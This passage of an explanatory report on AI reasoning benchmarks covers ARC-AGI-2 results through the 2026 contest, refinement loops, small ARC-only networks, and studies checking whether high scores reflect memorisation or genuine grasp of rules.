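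The figure of 4,000 is useful because companies often announce successes without saying how many problems they tried. It still doesn't allow a fair comparison with the Erdős test, because OpenAI chose the problems and published its prompts for only ten of the results.

The release also solved many of the Erdős problems at once. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions, because their training data ended in June or earlier, but future models might. Epoch AI therefore leaves out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compares all models on the rest. This keeps recall out of the comparison, but the test shrinks and changes as problems are removed. The problems that current methods can solve will tend to disappear first,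 so a later model could be much better than Astra and still score close to zero on what remains.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes a revision that removed three tests AI companies often cited in their marketing, including one based on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The next major version, 5.0, was in use by 1 November 2026, when Raschka (2026) added its scores to an online gallery of models. PYMNTS reported that Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index so that laboratories could not train on most of the test.

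Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests, which do not include GPQA, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In one of the nine, models carry out office tasks across several simulated business apps, using 657 tasks from a private part of an existing benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam remains, in a version with 1,000 questions that models answer without tools. The methodology marks both that version and a test on long documents as not private, and together they make up 15% of the index.

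When Artificial Analysis tests a commercial model, the hidden items are semi-private at best. Developers can also prepare for the general kind of task, since the methodology describes the tests in detail and links to sample tasks for at least one of them. Keeping questions private also leaves fewer people able to find mistakes in them. FrontierMath's problems were private too, and a corrected version took 19 months to appear.

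## ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 to December 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview scored 87.5% on the first version. The format stayed the same, but systems that had solved half of the original puzzles solved about 3% of the new ones. Less than two years later, four teams scored above 85% in a contest that allowed only modest hardware and no internet connection.

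### What changed in the puzzles

Chollet and colleagues started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, the year after the first contest. They wanted puzzles that brute-force search could not solve, so they made the grids larger and put more objects and concepts in each puzzle. Reviewers also compared the puzzles side by side and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved two.

The main change was to combine rules in one puzzle. Many of the original puzzles had a single rule, such as "objects fall down". In one of the new puzzles, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects, and fits each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each object's position depends on the previous one's. Some puzzles have a rule that changes with a cue in the grid, and others contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work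 out from the demonstrations.

In an ARC-AGI-2 version of the made-up puzzle, the solver might have to recolour the larger shape using a small key in one corner, and mirror it only if the grid has a blue border.

Longer rules make brute-force search much harder. The 2020 winner's operations, for example, can form about 8.2 trillion six-step pipelines. A fixed pipeline also cannot easily express a conditional rule, such as one that applies only when the border is blue.

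By May 2025, ARC Prize had these results on the semi-private tasks of both versions:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner (program search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects (2024 contest) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3, medium reasoning setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

A score of 3% means solving fewer than four of the 120 tasks, and Chollet and colleagues don't consider scores below 5% meaningful. The new puzzles were as hard for language models and systems trained specifically on ARC as for brute-force search.

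The redesign defeated the search programs of 2020, but a better-guided search could still solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. AlexNot starts from hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, changes its candidate programs step by step, and prefers those that describe the demonstrations most compactly.

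### How people did

This time the organisers ran the human tests themselves. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people tried candidate puzzles on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved, a much stronger incentive than the $10 that LeGris and colleagues had paid. Each solved puzzle typically took a little over two minutes. Participants' occupations and experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles were not clearly related to their results.

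The participants made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and got 62% of them right, which is the average human score of about 60%. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is often given as 100%, because at least two people solved each puzzle in the final evaluation sets. Both figures are correct, because the 100% is the score of the panel as a whole, like the 98.8% in LeGris and colleagues' study.

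The organisers ensured the 100% by keeping a puzzle only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. The panel would therefore have done very well on the final sets even if the average person had done badly. The 62% is a little lower than the 66% the organisers report for the final version because it includes many puzzles they later dropped.

The organisers also used the human results to balance the difficulty of the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets. People's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. In the first version the public tasks were easier, so a higher public score could have reflected either easier tasks or overfitting. With balanced sets, overfitting is the more likely explanation, although tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for machines.

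Chollet and colleagues also stopped telling entrants their scores on the private tasks after every submission, as earlier contests had done. They used the semi-private tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and kept the private ones for the final ranking, so entrants could no longer tune their programs to the private tasks by submitting repeatedly.

### Refinement loops

Much of the progress in 2025 came from what ARC Prize (2025) called refinement loops. A language model proposes rules, a program checks them against the demonstrations, and the model revises the most promising ones until one reproduces every demonstration. Greenblatt's 2024 system had used the same idea, but relied mostly on having GPT-4o write a large number of programs. Later systems relied more on revision. Jeremy Berman, who had led the public leaderboard in 2024, replaced Python programs with rules in English.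 English can describe rules that are awkward to program, but a language model has to apply them and may make mistakes. Eric Pang kept using Python, and his system built up a library of useful functions as it ran. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 29.4% for Berman's system, which used xAI's Grok-4, and 26.0% for Pang's.

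By the end of 2025, companies' models could score higher than this without an outside loop, and adding one could still raise their scores substantially. The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Early in 2026, Johan Land built a system that produces many candidate answers and chooses among them, which he described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). All the scores below are for the semi-private tasks.

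| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | by February 2026 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but cost 38 times as much as the model alone. Within a few months, GPT-5.2 Pro matched the result at half the price without an outside loop. ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build such methods into their own systems.

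Reasoning models already do something similar when they check and correct their own work. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its answer might break one of the rules it had identified and began rechecking the arrangement. But longer reasoning is not always needed. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is designed to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

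Later in February 2026, a new version of Deep Think scored 84.6% on the semi-private tasks. Scores reached 92.5% in July, and OpenAI's own table in September listed a score of 95.0%. The cost had also fallen. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July newsletter article by Alberto, reported that GPT-5.6 scored more than 90% on both versions of the benchmark at a negligible cost per task.

A refinement loop works only if the program can measure whether one rule is better than another. ARC's demonstrations make this easy because they include the correct outputs. ARC Prize concluded that AI could now reliably handle a kind of task if the model had enough knowledge of the field and a way to check its answers. One can infer less from the scores because many practical problems provide no such check, as Pfister and Jud had pointed out about o3-preview.

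### The contest on limited hardware

Commercial models could not enter ARC Prize's contests because entrants had to submit a program that ran offline on four Nvidia L4 graphics chips. The program had 12 hours to finish 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private, or 12 minutes of one chip's time per task. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private tasks, at about $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

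#### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

NVARC used test-time training, as the ARChitects had in 2024, but it also trained its model beforehand on a huge number of practice puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the preparation, which went roughly like this:

1. A language model wrote new puzzles and the code for them.
2. The team ran the code to check that it worked.
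3. They combined these puzzles with existing ones. This gave 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic.
4. They made altered copies, which brought the total to 3.26 million training examples.
5. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on these examples, after cutting its vocabulary to 16 symbols. Ten of the symbols stood for colours, and the rest marked things such as the end of a row.

The resulting model could write only coloured grids. Its training data did not include the hidden puzzles, but it did include about 100,000 others of the same general type. This was targeted training on a very large scale, and the contest rules allowed it.

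Nguyen and Trinh tried to make better practice puzzles, with demonstrations that point to one rule and rules that differ from those of other puzzles. Running a puzzle's code shows that it produces grids, but doesn't test either property. The pair built 12,000 rules by combining simple operations, such as choosing an object, changing its shape and drawing the result. They ran the rules on the same test inputs and rejected any that behaved too much like one they already had. They also rejected a puzzle if a slightly different rule would explain its demonstrations, or if any of 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying the input, would solve it. This left almost 96,000 puzzles.

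The new synthetic puzzles did not help. NVARC's model averaged 29.0% on the semi-private tasks before any extra training and 31.7% after further training on real ARC puzzles. No version trained on the synthetic puzzles scored higher than that. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, because repeated runs of the same system typically differ by about two points. The model had also already seen millions of synthetic examples.

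The new puzzles differed from real ones in several ways. For example, every input had a colour key in the same form, and 84% of the outputs were smaller than their inputs, compared with 23% in the public evaluation set. A model could get very good at such puzzles without improving on ARC. NVARC's own synthetic puzzles may have worked better because they were closer to the real ones. If so, much of its model's skill was local generalisation, and the quality of the training puzzles mattered because it determined how closely they resembled the hidden ones.

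#### The 2026 results

During 2026, general reasoning models that anyone could download became competitive with models built for ARC. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% on the semi-private tasks when ARC Prize tested it without the contest's time limit. On the contest hardware, Nguyen and Trinh could run it for about 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two.

They first scored 26.8% with this model. They raised the score to 44.0%, mostly by managing the time better and by having the model write a program after each answer, then checking the program against the demonstrations. Training the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions helped less.

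Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which consists of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. They removed the experts that mattered least for ARC and for programming, which freed memory and let the model process more puzzles at once.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private tasks (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Three other teams also passed the 85% target. ARC Prize had promised the Grand Prize to the top score whether or not anyone reached 85%, because this was the last official contest to use ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026).

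Chen's system used openly available AI models and ran offline, so it could not query a commercial model during the test. Entrants could use commercial models beforehand, for instance to write practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not sent the private tasks to AI companies, so Chen's score is even less likely than the commercial models' scores to come from recalled answers. The score still can't show developer-aware generalisation, because all entrants knew what kind of puzzle to expect and had more than 1,000 public examples to train on.

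At the end of 2025, the best contest entry was about 30 points behind the best commercial system. A year later, the best entry was less than four points below the 95.0% in OpenAI's September table, although the two scores may come from different tasks. Doing well on ARC-AGI-2 therefore did not require the money and computing power that some systems had used.

### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

In 2025, Chollet and colleagues suspected that models were overfitting to ARC without having seen any of the hidden puzzles. They called this knowledge-dependent overfitting. They argued that reasoning models can adapt to new tasks, but only when those tasks are fairly close to what they already know. A model trained on the large amount of public ARC material may therefore do well on the hidden puzzles but poorly on equally simple problems of an unfamiliar kind.

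The evidence came from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as rows of numbers, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. A model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers only about one time in 90, and a model that had never encountered ARC would have had little reason to mention colours at all.

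The colour names are very strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. The puzzle files contain only numbers, so it probably learned the colours from something else, such as code that draws the grids or articles about the benchmark. People had been writing about ARC online since 2019. The colour names don't show that the model had learned the solutions to the public puzzles, and they give no reason to think that hidden ones had leaked. They also don't show whether Google had trained it on ARC deliberately, and ARC Prize said it could not tell.

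It is also unclear how much the exposure helped. Recognising a puzzle as ARC could help a model look for objects, symmetries and counting, and ignore many other patterns in the numbers, but the model would still have to find the particular rule. In the made-up puzzle, knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to work out that the larger shape should be kept and mirrored.

Exposure to ARC puzzles was not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' 2024 system, which was trained extensively on ARC-style puzzles, scored 2.5%. The released o3 scored 3.0%, even though the original puzzles had been online for more than five years. Later models could also learn from the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so some of their improvement may come from more relevant practice. The rest must come from better use of what they had learned, such as through longer reasoning and more checking. ARC Prize described the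 models' new ability to adapt as real progress.

### Small networks that only do ARC

Some of the most surprising results came from networks that had never read a word of text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has about seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. NVARC's model had about four billion. The small network learns only from ARC data, and improves its answer in steps:

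1. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the output grid, and a set of numbers that serves as its working notes.
2. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current guess.
3. It uses the new notes to improve the guess.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 16 times.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still and has no training before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with a new, random network and spends about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card training it to describe the puzzle's grids as briefly as possible. If the outputs are mirror images of the inputs, the shortest description will use that fact, and the same description can then fill in the missing output.

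Researchers at the technology company Cognizant were trying to train a program to guide an evolutionary search, and built a larger network of this kind to supply possible answers. The search worked less well than they had hoped, but the network did very well without it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that training the 75-million-parameter network and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

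| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Eight of Cognizant's networks together | 600 million | about 80% | about 22% |

Cognizant measured its own results, and its ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation tasks, so they are less reliable than verified scores on hidden ones. Still, a network that can't hold a conversation or add two numbers did better than the average person in LeGris and colleagues' study, who solved 60.2% of the same tasks with two attempts per puzzle. It also came within seven points of the six-sample run of o3-preview, which Chollet had called a breakthrough and which solved 82.8%.

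In one respect, these networks are what Chollet was looking for, because they start with no knowledge from the internet and learn from about a thousand puzzles. Under his formula, experience would lower their rating very little. Their scores are also less likely than a language model's to come from recall.

But their developers knew a great deal about ARC and built some of that knowledge into them. Cognizant's network represents each grid in two dimensions, so it doesn't have to learn that one cell is above another. It also trains on altered copies of the puzzles, from which it learns that certain changes to a grid leave the rule intact. Under Chollet's formula, this help would count as priors, as would the 2020 winner's 142 operations.

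The puzzles' similarity to each other also helps. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained another small network from scratch and says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. His network also trains on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It still has to work out how the concepts combine in each new puzzle.

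A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore shows that a system can learn rules about coloured grids from a few examples, an ability that can exist without any other. Arguing that a language model with the same score has general intelligence requires other evidence, such as its performance on quite different tasks. However, the small networks' scores don't show that the language model solves the puzzles in the same narrow way.

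Cognizant's network scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, much lower than on the first version, while the best language models scored over 90% on both. The second version might require broader abilities, but the difference may not last. Faisal reports that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard. NVARC's much larger model won the contest a year earlier with a lower score, though on the private tasks.

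## Checks on what a high score measures

By late 2026, the best systems scored over 90% on both versions of ARC-AGI, while a small network that could do nothing else solved about three quarters of the first version's public evaluation puzzles. Because such different systems can do well, researchers have looked for ways to learn more about a system than its score. They have given models new questions of the same difficulty, altered old questions, and asked models to state the rule behind an answer and use it in other ways.

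### New questions of the same difficulty

A model that has memorised part of a test should do worse on new questions that are just as hard. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on GSM8K.

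A team at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote another that took a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Finally, the team dropped some problems so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

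Three checks suggest that the new problems were about as hard as the old ones:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems on average and 4.36 of the new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

None of these checks is very sensitive. Only 14 people took the timed test, and the two old models were poor at arithmetic, so we could learn little about them from either set. But if the sets differed in difficulty, the timed test suggests that the new problems were slightly easier.

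The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models, including the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models, dropped little or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues suggested two reasons for this. The companies behind the strongest models may have kept test items out of their training data more carefully, or those models may be able to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. The researchers preferred the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

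A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems by itself and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the old ones, whether or not it could have solved them. Memorising helps only on problems it would otherwise get wrong, so:

drop on the new test = m × (1 − a)

If two models have each memorised 20% of a benchmark's answers, one that can solve 60% of the problems without memorisation will lose eight points on new problems of the same difficulty, and one that can solve 95% will lose one point. A small drop is therefore good evidence that a strong model doesn't owe its score to memorisation, but weak evidence that its training data was clean.

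Even the models whose scores dropped the most could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

To find out whether memorisation caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.36), but there were exceptions. A version of Mistral further trained on synthetic mathematics data had one of the largest drops, yet it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models did, and their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggested that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had kept whichever version of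 a model scored best on GSM8K.

GSM1k has the same style and difficulty as GSM8K, so it can detect memorised answers but not most of the effects of targeted training. A model that had practised on a million similar problems would do well on both.

### Altered copies

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question, enough for 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

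The same model's score varied a lot between versions of the test, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of that model's range. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Scores for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B barely dropped.

The researchers also made the questions longer. One question asked for the price of a 60-minute phone call that became cheaper after ten minutes, and longer versions added another price cut and then a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition. In another experiment, they added a remark that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. Every model did worse on these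 questions, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting remark generally did not help.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Part of their evidence is that scores varied between versions of the test, but chance alone could explain this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions will typically be about 18 points apart.

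Chance is a less likely explanation for 21 of 25 models doing relatively well on the originals. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, 21 or more would do relatively well on the originals only about once in 2,200 times. But all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, most models would score lower on the altered versions even without having memorised anything. The new numbers were kept in similar ranges to try to prevent this.

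The longer questions in GSM-Symbolic are harder for anyone, so a lower score on them doesn't show that a model can't reason. A lower score on the questions with irrelevant remarks is better evidence, because the arithmetic stays the same. However, a pupil who expects every number in a school problem to matter might also subtract the kiwis described as smaller than average. GSM-Symbolic says one would not expect a change of names to affect a pupil who understood the mathematics, but it includes no tests of pupils.

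#### Reading a fall from 95% to 88%

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 published questions right, but only 88 of 100 altered copies. The gap could be due to chance, the altered copies being harder, or memorisation of the published questions.

To judge whether it was chance, treat each set of questions as a random sample from a large pool. The 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98% for the first score and 80% to 93% for the second. For the difference between them, in percentage points, it is:

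7 ± 1.96 × √[(95 × 5 + 88 × 12) / 100] = 7 ± 7.7

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a slight rise. If each set had 1,000 questions and the scores were the same, the interval for the fall would be 4.6 to 9.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The tester can learn more by comparing each question with its copy. If seven answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided less than 2% of the time. If ten changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the score would fall by the same amount, but chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about 9% of the time.

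The copies could also be harder. If the new numbers made 28 of the questions harder, and the model's accuracy on those fell from 95% to 70%, its overall score would fall by seven points.

If memorisation caused the drop, the model can solve 88% of the questions and remembered the answers to seven of every 12 it could not solve. By the earlier formula, it would have memorised about 58% of the test, unless it was more likely to remember the answers to hard questions. A strong model must therefore have memorised much of the test for its score to drop even moderately.

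More questions would help to rule out chance. One could test whether the copies are harder by giving both sets to people, or to a capable model trained before the original questions came out. If they also score lower on the copies, the copies are probably harder, but if only later models do, memorisation is more likely.

#### Replacing the symbols

Some later studies changed how a problem was written rather than the numbers in it. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models addition problems in which words stood for the digits and signs, along with a table explaining the code. In one example, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for "34825 + 6071 =". The correct answer was 40896, but some models answered "Paris".

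The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes failed to recognise that they had to add, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 consistently recognised it. o1 made this mistake only when the words formed a question or request. The study used five additions for each type of wording, with ten repeats. All four models have since been superseded.

A later revision of *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar change to ARC on a more recent model, GPT-5.2. ARC's text format uses the digits 0 to 9 for colours, and some models have shown familiarity with this code. The researchers replaced the digits with punctuation marks and other symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. They ran the model twice on each version of the public evaluation puzzles.

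| | Digits | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The puzzles' rules were the same, so a solver that used only the shapes and colours should have done equally well. Beger and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits because it had trained on ARC tasks. The fall of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance on 400 puzzles, but the fall on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain because that set is smaller.

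But punctuation may be harder than digits for a language model to process, because a row of punctuation marks may not divide as neatly into one token per cell. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stood for red and 7 for green, would be a better test, since it would break the usual colour code without introducing unusual characters. If GPT-5.2 did worse on that version too, overfitting would be a much more convincing explanation. Even with the unfamiliar symbols, it solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so it did not depend entirely on the usual format.

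### Asking for the rule

The main experiment in the same paper, which first appeared in October 2025, tested whether models solve ARC-style puzzles for the right reasons. Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection of 160 simple puzzles that one of them, Melanie Mitchell, had published with two colleagues in 2023. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt at each grid and had to give its answer and the rule it had used. The researchers compared the results with answers and rules people gave in the 2023 study. When only one attempt was counted, people got 73% of the grids right.

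One researcher sorted each rule into one of three groups, and another checked the decision:

- An *intended* rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- An *unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else.
- An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numeric colour codes that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but for 5, 2, 8 the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's still gives 5. Claude's rule fitted all the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test grid, but it treated the colour codes as quantities, which a person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to do.

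The table shows results when the models received the puzzles as text, used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
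| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was 7%, or 9% excluding rules the researchers could not classify.

A rule that fits the demonstrations is not necessarily as good as the intended one, because the unintended rules often failed on the test grid. o3 got the right grid about 96% of the time when it gave an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it gave an unintended one (calculated from the paper's percentages). The designers' rules therefore predicted the answer better, as well as being more natural to people.

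#### Text and images

The models did much worse when they received the puzzles as images. In the next table, the shares of intended rules are out of all grids, including those the model got wrong. For the text puzzles, these shares are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Text: grid correct | Text: intended rule | Image: grid correct | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
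| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text, o3 and Gemini got many grids right without finding the intended rule, so their scores overstated how often they had grasped the concept. The text represented colours as digits, which gave the models extra patterns to use, such as which colour had the higher number. With images, all three models often described the right rule but produced the wrong grid, so their scores understated how often they had found the rule. They misjudged the grid's size or put an object slightly out of place, and one wrong cell is enough to fail. Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid.

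Claude's text score did not overstate its grasp of the rules. Claude gave the intended rule for about 30% of the grids it got wrong, and some of its answers failed only because they were in the wrong format. Its score without Python would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers had accepted other formats.

#### How far to trust the rules

The researchers checked whether each rule a model stated would produce the grid that came with it, and found that it did in more than 90% of cases. The stated rules are therefore a reasonable guide to how the models found their answers, but a model could still have used a different method from the one it described.

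Sorting the rules also takes judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. The models' rules also varied between runs. When the models were run three times on 48 grids, their rules fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall shares were stable.

The human and model results are not fully comparable. The 2023 study did not record people's rules for wrong answers, and nearly a fifth of the rules for correct answers were missing or unclear. If we count only the clear rules, people gave the intended rule for 54% of the grids, slightly below o3's 57%. The true human figure is almost certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much. People also worked from coloured images, while the models in the first table received numbers. People might have used numerical shortcuts too if they had worked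 from rows of digits.

By the end of 2026, all three models were more than a year and a half old and much better ones had replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The finding that a model can produce a correct grid using a poor rule still applies to any model that researchers test only on its answers.

### Using the same rule in other ways

A person who has worked out a puzzle's rule can normally do more than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) turns this into a benchmark. The name combines ARC with "Potemkin understanding", a term for when a model passes a test of a concept but can't use the concept in other ways.

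For each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, they had one program that produced new examples and another that checked answers. These let them test five uses of a rule. In the made-up puzzle from the section on ARC, the rule was to keep the larger of two shapes and mirror it. The five tests for that puzzle would be:

1. **Definition.** Write a program that picks out the larger shape and mirrors it. The program must work on the original examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 new ones.
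2. **Classification.** Look at five pairs of grids and say which follow the rule. All five answers must be right.
3. **Generation.** Make up a new pair of grids that follows the rule.
4. **Editing.** Correct a faulty pair, such as one in which the shape has not been mirrored, without changing too much of it.
5. **Inversion.** Given an output grid, draw an input that would lead to it. Here, any grid with the mirrored shape and a smaller one would do.

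The researchers tested five models, mostly at low reasoning settings, and ran everything twice. The figures below are percentages of puzzles. The last row shows how often a model would pass all five tests if success on one were unrelated to success on the others.

| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ARC test | 84.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 72.9 |
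| Definition | 73.6 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 56.6 |
| Classification | 83.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 42.4 |
| Generation | 77.2 | 88.0 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| Editing | 84.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Inversion | 85.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| All five | 46.6 | 58.2 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| All five, if unconnected | 34.0 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 8.1 |

The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. GPT-5.4 could use the rule in all five ways for at most 55% of the puzzles it solved in the ordinary way, and the share would be that high only if it had solved every puzzle on which it passed all five tests.

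Much of this drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The individual tests were often no harder than ordinary ARC, and Kimi scored higher on each of them.

To allow for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. It failed at least one of five different tests in 25.5% of trials, and at least one of five repeats of a single test in 20.2%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappeared when they left out Generation (15.0% against 14.4%). Most of these failures therefore came from unreliability that repeating a single test would also have exposed. GPT-5.4 was unreliable on most of the puzzles, failing at least one of ten further rounds of tests on 15 of the 20.

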